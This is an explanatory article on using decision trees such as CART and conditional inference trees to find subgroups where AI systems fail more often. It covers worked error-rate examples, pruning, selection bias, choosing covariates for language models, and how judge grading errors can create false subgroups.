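# Finding and displaying failure subgroups in AI evaluations with decision trees

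## What is a failure subgroup, and why look for one with a tree?

A failure subgroup is a set of test examples that share a recorded property, such as their language, and on which an AI system fails more often than on the rest. Evaluators look for these groups because most evaluations end in a single average, which doesn't show where the failures are. A medical system that is right 95% of the time can still be highly unreliable for one under-represented group of patients if most of its mistakes fall on them. This example comes from *Towards Accountable AI* (Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz, 2018), an early attempt to describe an AI system's failures with decision trees.

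A decision tree is a statistical method that divides examples into groups with different outcomes. It splits the whole set in two by one property, splits each part again by the same property or another, and stops at a modest number of final groups, called leaves. Statisticians have mostly fitted trees to facts about people, such as their income or whether they survived an illness. In error analysis, the outcome is whether an AI system got an example wrong.

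### The evaluation as a table

Fitting a tree requires a table with one row per example. Every benchmark run already produces the data for it, as the position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out, but evaluators routinely discard that data once they have the aggregate score. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) propose a shared file format that can keep the rows. A companion file to the overall result holds each prompt, the model's output, its score and any further information about the example. This file is optional, however, and someone who has only the averages cannot fit a tree.

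The tree uses two kinds of column, a per-example outcome and covariates. The per-example outcome is the result for one example, which may be pass or fail, a loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse), or a harm score. A covariate is a recorded property of the example that the tree may use to divide the set. Some performance measures cannot serve as per-example outcomes. Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining*, give the area under the ROC curve as one such measure. It measures how often a classifier ranks a positive example above a negative one, so it needs a pair of examples and has no value for a single row.

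An invented case will make the rest concrete. An assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 of them wrong. The table has two covariates, the length of the question and its language. By language, the results are these:

| Questions | Number | Failed | Error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Non-English | 300 | 90 | 30.0% |
| English | 700 | 110 | 15.7% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% |

The non-English questions are a subgroup, which is a set of examples that share stated covariate values. Many papers call this a slice. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) defines a slice as a list of conditions that all hold at once, such as "country is Germany and gender is male", and treats shorter lists as easier to interpret.

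Three figures describe the failures in a subgroup. Its error rate is the share of its examples that failed, here 90 of 300, or 30%. Its error coverage is the share of all errors that fall inside it, here 90 of 200, or 45%. Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models*, the documentation for its error analysis tool, defines error rate and error coverage the same way. Lift is the subgroup's error rate minus the error rate of all other examples, here 30% minus 15.7%, or 14.3 percentage points.

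None of these measures is much use alone. Four questions that all failed would have an error rate of 100% but an error coverage of only 2%, so fixing them would barely lower the overall error rate. The full set of 1,000 questions has an error coverage of 100% but doesn't narrow down where the failures occur. English questions fail less often than average but still account for 55% of the failures, so a team that fixed every non-English failure would still have 110 errors and an overall error rate of 11%. Lift gives a rough idea of a subgroup's excess failures. If the non-English questions had failed at the English rate, about 47 would have failed instead of 90.

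Lift compares a subgroup with the rest of the data. Chung and colleagues make the same comparison for a slice and call the rest of the data its counterpart. Compared with the overall error rate of 20%, the non-English questions would look only 10 points worse, because the overall rate includes them. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they give different numbers, and the difference grows as the subgroup makes up more of the data.

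### Groups fixed in advance, and their combinations

The simplest way to find differences that an average hides is to choose some groups beforehand and report the result for each. This often works, and it is now a reporting standard in machine learning, according to *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026). Chung and colleagues illustrate it with a random forest, a standard type of classifier, that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its average loss over 30,000 people is 0.35, where random guessing would score about 0.69. Anyone who broke the results down by education would see the loss rise from 0.44 among people with a bachelor's degree to 0.49 with a master's and 0.56 with a doctorate.

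Someone has to think of a subgroup before they can check it. Chung and colleagues observe that practitioners do not necessarily know all the important groups in advance, even after working with the data for a long time. Even a complete list of single covariates can miss the problem. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give an extreme example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. A population is split evenly by race (black or white) and, independently, by gender, and a classifier gives a positive decision to all black men and white women and to no one else. Men, women, black people and white people each get a positive decision half the time. Checking race or gender alone therefore shows no disparity, even though black women never get a positive decision and black men always do.

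Milder cases occur in practice. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations after applying standard learning methods to real datasets, and a later review, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), reports that common fairness algorithms often satisfy their constraints for single attributes while substantially violating them for combinations. The invented assistant's table by language would not show such a problem either, because it would look identical whether the 90 non-English failures were spread evenly over short and long questions or nearly all came from long ones.

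Checking every combination of covariate values is feasible with two covariates, but the number of combinations grows quickly as more are added. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness* advises researchers to cross the two or three attributes that matter most to the decision, where sample sizes allow, which is sensible if one knows which attributes those are. A table with ten covariates of five values each has 50 groups defined by one covariate, 1,125 defined by two and 15,000 defined by three. If each covariate may take any of its values or be left open, the total is about 60 million. In a set of 1,000 examples, most of these groups would be nearly empty, since crossing just three covariates gives 125 cells with an average of eight examples each.

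Dropping all limits on what counts as a group does not help either. Kearns and colleagues note that one could then accuse any imperfect classifier of failing the "subgroup" made up of exactly the examples it got wrong. That group has an error rate of 100%, but an evaluator learns nothing from it. A useful subgroup needs a description that someone could apply to a new example before knowing the outcome.

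### What a tree offers

A tree searches only some of the combinations of covariates. It splits the data on one covariate, then chooses the next one separately within each part. It can therefore reveal that length matters for non-English questions but not for English ones, even if nobody proposed testing that combination.

The tree puts each of the 1,000 questions in exactly one leaf, so the failures in the leaves add up to 200 and the error coverages to 100%. Some methods can return overlapping groups. Slice Finder, the tool that Chung and colleagues built, also offers a broader search that can return "Germany" and "bachelor's degree" as two separate findings, so a German graduate counts in both.

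The conditions on the path to each leaf also describe it in words. In the standard example, from the late 1970s, researchers in San Diego recorded 19 variables for 215 heart-attack patients, and a tree reduced these to three questions: the patient's lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours, the patient's age, and whether the patient had sinus tachycardia, a pattern of abnormally fast heartbeat. According to the American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree*, the tree was more accurate than any other known test for the risk of death within 30 days.

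However, a tree's description of a subgroup is only as clear as the covariates it splits on. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) fitted trees to the errors of image classifiers that newer models have since replaced. One leaf had an error rate of 31.8%, a rise of 10.9 points, and contained 45.6% of all failures, similar to the invented non-English group. The leaf was defined by internal feature 1634 having a value below 1.3779, and a person has to look at the images to learn what that means.

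An ordinary tree can also miss subgroups because it picks one covariate at a time. It can pass over a perfectly balanced pattern like the one Kearns and colleagues describe, where neither race nor gender makes any difference alone. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. James Morgan, who helped invent the method, once added a look-ahead option to catch such offsetting effects. He and his co-authors never found any and dropped the option, according to *History and Future of Binary Segmentation Programs* by Morgan, Solenberger and Nagara.

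### From survey research to model errors

The method began with household surveys. In 1963 Morgan and John Sonquist described automatic interaction detection, a procedure for data in which the effect of one variable depends on another. William Belson had proposed something similar for market research in England in 1959. One of the Michigan group's later examples divides 5,235 family heads into groups with different average hourly earnings. The overall average is $13.02, but married men of 40 or over with a college degree average $28.04, and single people without one average $8.55. Researchers had long divided their data this way by hand, but the program did it "with prestated strategy and in a reproducible way", according to the University of Michigan's *Search* page.

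Loh (2014), in *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees*, counts this as the first published regression tree algorithm and says that statisticians at first took little interest. Those who did mostly found faults. Einhorn showed by simulation in 1972 that the procedure could severely overfit, meaning it fitted chance patterns in the sample as if they were real structure. Interest revived with CART (classification and regression trees), which Leo Breiman and three co-authors published in 1984. CART grows a tree that is too large and then cuts it back to the size that predicts best on data left out of the fitting.

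Medical researchers took up trees because they already needed to find subgroups. Epidemiologists use trees to find parts of a population with similar outcomes, and *Decision trees in epidemiological research* (Venkatasubramaniam, Wolfson and colleagues, 2017) reviews this work. In treatment trials, researchers want to know how much difference the treatment makes. *Subgroup Analysis via Recursive Partitioning* (Su, Tsai and colleagues, 2009) adapts CART to look for groups in which a treatment works well and groups in which it does nothing or causes harm.

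The present method replaces the treatment effect with a model's errors. Nushi and colleagues did this in 2018 for an image-captioning system, and in the same year Slice Finder fitted CART trees to misclassified examples. *Automatic Generation of Attention Rules For Containment of Machine Learning Model Errors* (2023) lists Slice Finder, Microsoft's tool and a third called FreaAI as programs that use decision trees to isolate concentrations of error. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers seem to have read little of each other's work on this. When Zhang and colleagues published their trees for model performance in 2025, they knew of only one earlier data-driven method for finding such subgroups, and it was designed for repeated measurements over time.

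### Where, why, and whether it will happen again

A leaf with a high error rate is evidence that failures concentrate there, but not that its covariates explain them or that the next batch of examples will show the same pattern. The failure rates of 30% on the non-English questions and 15.7% on the English ones describe only these 1,000 questions.

The captioning system shows how much work it takes to reach the second conclusion. The system was a winner of a 2015 competition, and newer models have since replaced it. Nushi and colleagues' tree had a leaf with many failures, containing pictures of kitchens in which someone was standing. The tree did not explain why the system failed on them. The researchers looked at the pictures, compared the system's captions with ones people had written, and concluded that "standing" was too generic because people preferred captions that mentioned cooking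 or preparing food. This explanation is plausible and could be tested by changing the captions, but it came from the researchers' inspection rather than from the tree.

For the invented assistant, the language of a question might cause the failures, or it might only be correlated with the cause. Non-English questions may be longer, cover harder subjects, or be graded less reliably. A tree can make these explanations harder to tell apart, because when two covariates are closely correlated, it may use one and leave out the other altogether. Length could therefore contribute to failures even if it does not appear in the tree. Loh traces the observation of this effect, known as masking, to a 1973 paper by Doyle.

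Whether the pattern will recur depends partly on how the evaluator found it. If they decided beforehand to compare languages, they can take the 14.3 points as a fair estimate for similar questions, with the usual sampling error. If language came out on top after a search through dozens of covariates, the figure is probably too high, because the search favours differences that chance has enlarged. This is called the selection effect. Zhang and colleagues warn that error estimates for leaves are likely biased when the same data are used to build the tree and measure its groups, and they recommend measuring on separate examples. Morgan and colleagues are less worried about the early divisions of a large sample, which they call "extremely reliable", but they concede that the last few may be due to chance unless the user has held back some data for testing.

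## How does a decision tree find subgroups with high error rates?

A decision tree finds subgroups with high error rates by choosing, at each step, the split that best separates bad outcomes from good ones. CART, a procedure from 1984, is still the standard way to do this, and it needs no changes when every example has its own outcome. Zhang and colleagues run ordinary CART software with the model's loss on each example as the value to predict.

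### Choosing a split

CART considers covariates one at a time. For a numeric covariate such as length, it tries every threshold, sending examples at or below the threshold to one group and the rest to the other. For a categorical covariate such as subject area, it tries different ways of dividing the categories into two groups. It keeps the split that leaves the least variation in outcomes within the two groups.

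The usual measure of variation is the sum of squares, which is the total of the squared differences between each outcome in a group and the group's average. If a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, a group of n examples with error rate p contains np failures, each contributing (1 − p)², and n(1 − p) passes, each contributing p². The total simplifies to n·p·(1 − p), which is zero when all the examples have the same outcome and largest when half of them fail.

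The invented assistant got 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, so its sum of squares before any split is 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 160. Suppose that 250 of the questions are longer than 800 words and that 100 of these failed. The two candidate splits compare as follows:

| Split | First group | Second group | Sum of squares left | Saving |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Language | 300 non-English, 90 failed | 700 English, 110 failed | 155.7 | 4.3 |
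| Length at 800 words | 250 long, 100 failed | 750 short, 100 failed | 146.7 | 13.3 |

Splitting on length reduces impurity about three times as much, so CART splits on length first. A real run would also try every other threshold, and the example assumes none of them works better than 800 words.

A quicker way to calculate a split's saving is (n₁n₂/n) × (p₁ − p₂)², where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups and p₁ and p₂ are their error rates. The gap in error rates matters most because the formula squares it, but the sizes matter too. A split that isolated four questions with a 100% error rate would save only 2.6, less than the split by language. An unusually low error rate increases the saving just as a high one does, so some splits may mainly pick out questions the system usually gets right.

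The same procedure works for a loss or a harm score, but squaring the differences gives extreme values a lot of influence. One response with a harm score of 100 could determine a split by itself if the others score between 0 and 10. Zhang and colleagues allow absolute differences instead of squared ones, which reduces the influence of extreme values.

### Repeating the search and deciding when to stop

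CART now searches the long and short questions separately. Of the 250 long questions, 80 are non-English, with 48 failures, and 170 are English, with 52. Splitting them by language saves 4.7. The 750 short questions consist of 220 non-English ones with 42 failures and 530 English ones with 58, and here language saves only 1.0. If the evaluator requires every split to save at least 2, the tree ends with three leaves:

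| Leaf | Questions | Failed | Error rate | Error coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Long, non-English | 80 | 48 | 60.0% | 24% |
| Long, English | 170 | 52 | 30.6% | 26% |
| Short | 750 | 100 | 13.3% | 50% |

The table by language alone showed a gap of 14 percentage points. The tree shows a gap of 29 points among long questions. Short questions have a gap of 8 points (19.1% against 10.9%), but the tree doesn't show it because splitting them by language improved the splitting criterion too little. A leaf can therefore contain subgroups with different error rates.

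Instead of requiring a minimum saving, CART as its inventors designed it prunes an overgrown tree by adding a penalty, α, for each leaf. For a given α, it looks for the pruned tree with the lowest cost, where the cost is the sum of squares plus α times the number of leaves. When α is zero, extra leaves cost nothing. As α rises, the least useful splits drop out. If the full tree had also split the short questions by language, pruning would produce this sequence:

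| Leaves | Sum of squares | Lowest cost when α is |
|---:|---:|---|
| 4 | 140.9 | below 1.0 |
| 3 | 142.0 | 1.0 to 4.7 |
| 2 | 146.7 | 4.7 to 13.3 |
| 1 | 160.0 | above 13.3 |

A penalty of 2 gives the same three leaves as the minimum saving of 2. The two rules can give different trees when a weak split leads to a strong one, because pruning evaluates whole branches.

The evaluator can choose the penalty by cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, ten parts, grow a tree on nine, prune it at each penalty, and check how well the leaf averages predict the outcomes in the tenth. They repeat this until each part has been held out once, then pick the penalty with the lowest average error. Under the more cautious 1-SE rule, they pick the simplest tree whose error is within one standard error of the lowest.

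Pruning removes most splits on covariates unrelated to the outcome. Venkatasubramaniam and colleagues simulated 10,000 datasets of 250 cases in which none of the six covariates was related to the outcome. Unpruned CART split the data every time. CART with ordinary pruning split it in 5.6% of the datasets, and CART pruned with the 1-SE rule in 0.03%. However, when they simulated data with seven real groups, both kinds of pruned tree typically found only three to five. They attribute this to several groups having very similar averages.

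### Why CART favours covariates with many possible cuts

Length had an unfair advantage over language in the first split. Language can divide the questions in only one way, but length can divide them between any two neighbouring values, which may allow several hundred cuts. Each cut is another opportunity for a chance difference to look like a good split. Categorical covariates with many values have the same advantage, since ten subject areas can be divided in two in 511 ways. Venkatasubramaniam and Wolfson (2021) note in *visTree* that CART is more likely to choose a continuous covariate than a binary one if both have a similar association with the outcome.

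The advantage is too small to explain the result for the invented assistant. A single cut on a covariate unrelated to failure would save about 0.16 on average, and even the best of several hundred such cuts would rarely save as much as 2, whereas the cut on length saved 13.3. The bias matters more when the real differences are weak, as they often are further down a tree.

Pruning does not fix this selection bias. Hothorn, Hornik and Zeileis (2004), in *Unbiased recursive partitioning*, observe that pruning can solve overfitting, but the bias still seriously affects how people interpret the tree. A pruned tree can have a sensible number of leaves and still split on the wrong covariate. Nembrini (2019), in *Prediction or interpretability?*, considers the bias generally less important for single trees than for random forests, because stopping rules prevent uninformative splits. This is less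 reassuring for error analysis than for prediction, because a team may spend weeks investigating whichever covariate the tree splits on.

### Testing first and cutting afterwards

Hothorn, Hornik and Zeileis (2006) designed conditional inference trees to remove the bias. CART chooses the covariate and the threshold together, whereas a conditional inference tree first chooses the covariate with a statistical test and then looks for a threshold.

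The permutation test shuffles the outcomes while leaving the covariates unchanged. If language had nothing to do with failure, the 200 failures could just as easily have fallen on any other 200 questions. The p-value is the share of all possible shuffles that produce an association at least as strong as the observed one. For language, it is about two in ten million. The software normally calculates the p-value from a formula because there are too many shuffles to try them all.

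Each covariate gets one test, however many cuts it allows. Hothorn, Hornik and Zeileis explain in *ctree*, the guide to their software, that p-values put covariates of different types on a common scale. A covariate with hundreds of values is then no more likely to get a small p-value than one with two values if neither is related to failure, so selection is no longer biased toward covariates that allow many cuts.

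The tree selects the covariate with the smallest p-value, provided that this p-value is small enough after a correction for the number of covariates. With m covariates, the correction turns a p-value of P into 1 − (1 − P)^m. If there are ten covariates and the smallest p-value is 0.01, the corrected value is 0.096, and the tree stops because this is above the usual limit of 0.05. If the corrected value is below the limit, the tree splits the data at the cut on that covariate that best separates the outcomes, then repeats the procedure in each group.

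The test depends on the types of the two variables. *The Power of Unbiased Recursive Partitioning* (Schlosser, Hothorn and Zeileis, 2019) gives the defaults as a correlation test for two numeric variables, essentially an analysis of variance for one numeric and one categorical variable, and a chi-squared test for two categorical variables. Venkatasubramaniam and colleagues had described the test as using a regression coefficient. Nembrini corrected this in 2019, but Venkatasubramaniam and Wolfson gave a similar description two years later. The mistake has little practical effect for two numeric variables, because testing their correlation is nearly the same as testing the slope of a simple regression.

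Venkatasubramaniam and colleagues recommend conditional inference trees partly because they are simpler to build and interpret. Nembrini replies that these trees are usually smaller only because the software's default settings are stricter, and that evaluators should cross-validate both methods. The example of the invented assistant supports Nembrini's point. CART did not split the short questions further because of its minimum saving of 2. Language has a p-value of about 0.003 among those questions, so a conditional inference tree that had made the same first split would split them again and end with at least four leaves.

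The difference between the two methods grows with the amount of data. Suppose a benchmark has 100,000 questions, and a split would divide them into halves with error rates of 20.5% and 19.5%. The p-value for this gap is below 0.0001, so a conditional inference tree could make the split. But the split would remove less than 0.02% of the sum of squares, far below the 1% that rpart, the standard R implementation of CART, requires by default. For large evaluations, a p-value limit alone will produce many subgroups whose error rates are too similar to matter.

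The default test can also miss real patterns because it looks for outcomes that rise or fall steadily with a numeric covariate. For example, a model might fail 30% of the questions in both the shortest and longest quarters, but only 10% in the middle half. If the lengths are symmetrically distributed, length and failure are uncorrelated, and the test would probably not select length. CART would find a cut on length that reduces impurity by 3.3.

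Schlosser and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in simulations with 250 observations. When the outcome changed abruptly at a point that only the top 10% of values exceeded, conditional inference trees chose the right covariate less often than MOB, a related method that tests all possible cuts and adjusts the p-value to account for this. When the change was gradual, conditional inference trees did better. An evaluator who expects failures only on the longest prompts therefore has a reason to prefer MOB or pruned CART. The simulations also suggest keeping a graded loss or harm score where one exists, since recording only whether the numbers were above or below zero never helped and often made the relevant covariate harder to detect.

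The p-value printed at a split is also not a test of the threshold. In a dataset on eating habits, both CART and a conditional inference tree first split people at the same hunger score. *Tree-Values* reports that the conditional inference tree gave this split a p-value below 0.001, while a test designed for CART splits gave 0.44. The two tests have different null hypotheses. The conditional inference tree's p-value is evidence that hunger is related to calorie intake, but not that intake changes at that particular score.

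### Measures that no single example possesses

The sum of squares does not work for the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which depends on pairs of examples. Suppose a classifier scores prompts for harmfulness, and a group contains three harmful prompts and four harmless ones, which form 12 harmful-harmless pairs. If the harmful prompt gets the higher score in nine of them, the AUC is 0.75.

Averaging the two groups' AUCs after a split does not give the original AUC. If one group gets two harmful prompts and one harmless prompt, and the other gets one harmful and three harmless, only five of the 12 harmful-harmless pairs remain within a group. The other seven no longer count towards either group's AUC.

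Zhang and colleagues' solution is to compare the groups directly. They calculate the performance measure in each group, take the difference, divide it by its standard error and square the result:

s = [(performance in group 1 − performance in group 2) / standard error of the difference]²

The tree chooses the covariate and threshold with the largest s. This only requires a performance estimate for each group and an estimate of its uncertainty, and a standard formula based on pairs provides both for AUC. The rule also works for pass/fail outcomes, where it gives results similar to CART's:

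| Split | Sum of squares saved | s |
|---|---:|---:|
| All questions, by length | 13.3 | 63.6 |
| All questions, by language | 4.3 | 22.9 |
| Long questions, by language | 4.7 | 20.1 |
| Short questions, by language | 1.0 | 7.5 |

If two groups chosen in advance have the same true performance, s follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples and exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. But the tree picks the split with the largest s among many candidates, so comparing that s with 3.84 is not a valid test. Because the method still searches all covariates and thresholds together, it should also favor covariates with many possible cuts, as CART does.

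As before, the method prunes the tree by adding up s over all the splits, subtracting a penalty for each split, and using cross-validation to choose the tree with the highest total. Zhang and colleagues use a penalty of 4 by default when they calculate this total on the left-out data. This penalty is stricter there than it would be on the full data, because each left-out part is small and real differences produce smaller values of s. In their simulations, trees pruned this way rarely included irrelevant covariates but often missed real subgroups.

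### Leaf size, rare failures and weights

Small leaves can have extreme error rates by chance. Venkatasubramaniam and colleagues allowed leaves of seven cases in their simulations. If the true error rate is 20%, about one in seven random groups of that size will have at least three failures, an error rate of 43% or more. A higher minimum leaf size prevents the tree from creating groups this small.

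*Error Analysis*, a guide to the ER-Evaluation software for checking systems that match records to people, fits a tree to real errors in matching patents to inventors, using results from December 2021. The overall error rate is 17%. One leaf has an error rate of 56% and a weight of 54 out of a total of 401, which makes it worth investigating. Two others have error rates of 100%, but their weights are only about 2 and 4. These tiny leaves appeared even though the tree had a depth limit of three, meaning at most three splits on the way to any leaf.

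A depth limit keeps the subgroup descriptions short and the number of subgroups small. A tree of depth three has at most eight leaves, each defined by at most three conditions. Zhang and colleagues used a depth of three and a minimum of 500 people per leaf to examine a lung-cancer risk model.

Rare failures require different settings. Suppose only 10 of the assistant's 1,000 questions had failed, eight of them non-English. The non-English error rate would be more than nine times the English one, but splitting by language would reduce the sum of squares by only 0.12, because the total would be just 9.9. A minimum reduction of 2 would prevent this split. Setting the minimum as a percentage of the original sum of squares works better, and this split would just pass rpart's default of 1%. Leaves also need to be larger. With a true error rate of 1%, a leaf of 100 examples has a 37% chance of containing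 no failures, which could make it look safe.

Weights let an evaluator correct for a test set that differs from real use. If non-English questions make up 30% of the test but only 10% of what users ask, the evaluator can count each one as a third of a question and each English question as nine-sevenths. The error rates for the two languages stay the same, but the saving from splitting by language falls from 4.3 to 1.8, below the minimum of 2. People sometimes weight failures more heavily than passes when failures are rare. This inflates the error rate in every leaf that contains both, so the evaluator has to recalculate the rates without the weights.

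An evaluator who already knows that models fail harder questions more often may want to find failures that difficulty does not explain. For a numeric outcome, Venkatasubramaniam and colleagues suggest using a regression to predict the outcome from known factors, such as difficulty, and then fitting the tree to the residuals. *Classification and regression trees for epidemiologic research* warns that this approach does not carry over easily to binary outcomes, so it suits losses better than pass/fail results.

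### Failures that appear only in combination

CART is a greedy method, which means that it takes the best split available now without checking what later splits it would make possible. That is why it can miss a perfectly balanced pattern like the one in Kearns and colleagues' example. Suppose the assistant also answers 400 questions about documents, and it often fails when the question and the document are in different languages:

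| | English document | French document | All documents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English question | 10 of 100 failed | 50 of 100 failed | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| French question | 50 of 100 failed | 10 of 100 failed | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| All questions | 60 of 200 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |

Splitting by the question's language doesn't reduce the original 84, because both groups have an error rate of 30%. Splitting by the document's language doesn't reduce it either. Making both splits would reduce it by 16, but a tree that requires each split to give a reduction won't make the first one.

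Growing a large tree and pruning it afterwards helps only if the tree happens to make the first split, which looks useless. In real data, some irrelevant covariate will nearly always improve the fit slightly by chance, and CART will split on that covariate instead. According to Loh (2009), in *Improving the Precision of Classification Trees*, methods that consider only the separate effect of each covariate at a split can include many irrelevant covariates or leave out important ones. Conditional inference trees have the same weakness because they also test covariates individually.

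When failures are less perfectly balanced, each covariate on its own shows some difference in error rate, but the difference can be too small to justify a split if the combination is rare. For example, 100 of 1,000 questions might contain a table and, independently, 100 might ask for a translation. Suppose the ten that do both always fail, and the rest fail 20% of the time. Splitting on tables reduces the total squared error by only 0.6, so a tree that requires a reduction of at least 2 stops before making this split. Splitting the table questions on translation would then have reduced the error by another 5.8. Growing the tree first and pruning it later is more likely to find the group, if the minimum leaf size allows a leaf of ten.

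An evaluator who suspects a particular combination can add it to the table as its own covariate. For example, if a column records whether the question and the document are in the same language, CART finds the mismatch in the first split and achieves the full reduction of 16.

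## What data does the tree need when the system is a language model?

A tree for a language model needs the same table of covariates and outcomes as any other tree, but the evaluator has to create most of it. A prompt is text, without ready-made columns like age and education in census records, and people can disagree about whether a long response counts as a failure.

### Where the covariates come from

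The easiest covariates to obtain are the labels that benchmark authors attach to their items, such as subject, source or risk category. These labels can reveal large differences in scores. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis of MATH, a set of competition problems, in which the overall score was 54% but scores by topic ranged from 27% to 74%. Models have improved a great deal since then. The paper adds that such labels are usually coarse and are hard to produce by hand for large benchmarks.

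Evaluators can also measure properties of the prompt text. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) calculated 35 properties of each prompt in the safety benchmark AIRBench, including its length, reading level and use of negation. A difficulty rating can come from the question's author, the number of reasoning steps required, or other models' results. It should not come from the tested model's results, because the rating would then repeat the outcome the tree is meant to predict.

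For less obvious properties, such as whether a question requires outside knowledge, an evaluator can ask another language model to label every prompt. Random labelling mistakes make real differences look smaller. Suppose a labeller put one in ten of the invented assistant's questions in the wrong language group, whether or not the assistant had failed on them. The error rates would change from 30.0% and 15.7% to 27.1% and 16.4%, and the gap would shrink from 14.3 points to 10.7. A model would rarely make this many mistakes when labelling languages, but it easily could with a vague property such as "needs careful reasoning".

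Bohacek and colleagues take covariates from inside a language model using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of features, each with an automatically generated description. They average scores by feature instead of fitting a tree, but a tree could use the features as columns. Most would be useless for any particular benchmark. Another language model rated the more than 45,000 features for Llama 3.1 8B, an older model, and judged between 4.9% and 34.5% of them relevant, depending on the benchmark. A tree that could split on all of them would have tens of thousands of chances to find a meaningless pattern.

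The most useful covariates also differ between models. In September 2026, Broadwater and Broadwater tested two small models that newer ones have since replaced. They gave different sets of covariates to XGBoost, a method that combines many small trees, and used it to rank prompts that had produced no failures in five runs. They then checked how many failures later appeared among the top 10%, compared with a random 10%:

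| Covariates | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Length alone, longest first | 0.82 times | 1.64 times |
| Benchmark metadata | 1.25 times | 1.50 times |
| 35 measured text properties | 2.48 times | 1.12 times |
| Text properties and embeddings | 2.54 times | 1.87 times |

Choosing the longest prompts was worse than choosing at random for Qwen but considerably better for Gemma. Embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, helped with Gemma, but a person cannot interpret a split on the 300th number in that list.

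### Why covariates should describe the question

Covariates should describe the input because the evaluator wants to know, before the model answers, which inputs it will fail on. A column recording whether a response stopped mid-sentence might separate failures from passes almost perfectly, but it describes a symptom of failure, so the evaluator could not use it to collect more questions of the same kind or to warn users away from them.

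Some methods group examples using information that exists only after a model has answered. SkillVerse (2025) clusters a judge's written criticisms of the responses, so a group about a particular mistake will have a high error rate. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups examples mainly by which models fail them, so nobody can place a new question in a group until those models have answered it.

If the task is instead to decide which finished responses a person should check, the tree can split on properties of the response, because the team will already have the responses. An evaluator may have a reference answer for every test question, but real users do not supply one, so a subgroup defined by the reference answer is useful only if someone could recognise it from the question.

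### Turning responses into outcomes

The simplest outcome is pass or fail, which works well when a program can check the answer. Harmful responses often need a graded score. The StrongREJECT benchmark, for example, calculates

harm score = (1 − r) × (c + s − 2) / 8

where r is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it did not, and c and s rate how convincing and specific the response is on scales from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0. A response that rates 3 for convincingness and 4 for specificity scores 0.625.

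A graded score gives the tree more information than pass or fail, but only if the grades are reliable. Broadwater and Broadwater used GPT-4o mini, an older model, as a judge to grade responses. One of them graded 200 of the same responses without seeing the judge's labels. The human and the judge agreed on 80% when the choice was pass or fail, but on only 49% when there were three levels of harm. Of the 77 responses that the judge put in the middle category, the human agreed on three and gave 57 the worst grade. A tree fitted to the judge's three-level scores would have treated those 57 as only moderately bad.

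We can't infer the judge's accuracy in the main experiment even from the 80% figure, because the judge had marked 45% of the validation sample as failures, compared with 7.5% of Qwen's responses and 0.6% of Gemma's in the full evaluation. The judge would need to be validated on a sample with a mix of passes and failures similar to the full evaluation's.

Language models can also give different responses to the same prompt. Broadwater and Broadwater ran 5,694 prompts five times each and then, separately, 150 times each. Qwen's share of unsafe responses was nearly the same in both sets (7.50% and 7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts with no unsafe responses in the five-run set, 790 had at least one in the 150-run set.

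"Failed at least once" is a risky outcome for a tree because it depends on the number of runs. If a model has a 1% chance of failing on each run, it has a 4.9% chance of failing at least once in five runs and a 78% chance in 150. An evaluator who ran English prompts 150 times and other prompts five times would find an English failure subgroup even if the model failed at the same rate on all prompts. Using the share of runs that failed avoids this problem.

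Using a separate row for each run inflates every split's saving. If the invented assistant answered each question five times with the same error rates, each saving would be five times as large. Splitting the short questions by language would then save about 5 instead of 1.0 and pass the minimum of 2, even though the evaluation still contained only 1,000 different questions. Using one row per question, with the share of failed runs as the outcome, avoids this.

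### How grading errors create a false subgroup

If a judge makes more mistakes on one kind of example, those mistakes alone can create a failure subgroup. Suppose the invented assistant actually fails 15.7% of the time in every language. About 47 of its 300 non-English answers would be wrong and 253 right. If the judge wrongly failed 43 of those 253, the evaluator would record 90 failures and see the whole 14.3-point gap, even though the judge had graded 86% of the non-English answers correctly.

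That is close to the agreement researchers report for real judges. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (April 2026) found that judges usually matched human annotators more than 85% of the time, but did notably worse in Igbo. *Fairness or Fluency?* (January 2026) reported that models comparing two answers in the same language performed best in European languages and worst in African ones. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that agreement between safety judges also depended on the harm category and what they were asked to assess.

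High overall accuracy can hide a concentration of judge errors in one kind of item. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (October 2026) reported that judges with a basic prompt were 96.6% accurate overall but only 61.8% accurate on ambiguous items, which accounted for 359 of their 406 errors. A tree fitted to those grades could easily split on a covariate related to ambiguity and make the judge's weakness look like the tested model's.

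Collecting more examples does not help if the same judge grades them, because it will probably repeat the same mistakes. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) advises researchers to validate a judge in every language they use it for. To check a suspicious leaf, people should grade a sample from it and another from the remaining examples, and compare the judge's accuracy on the two samples.

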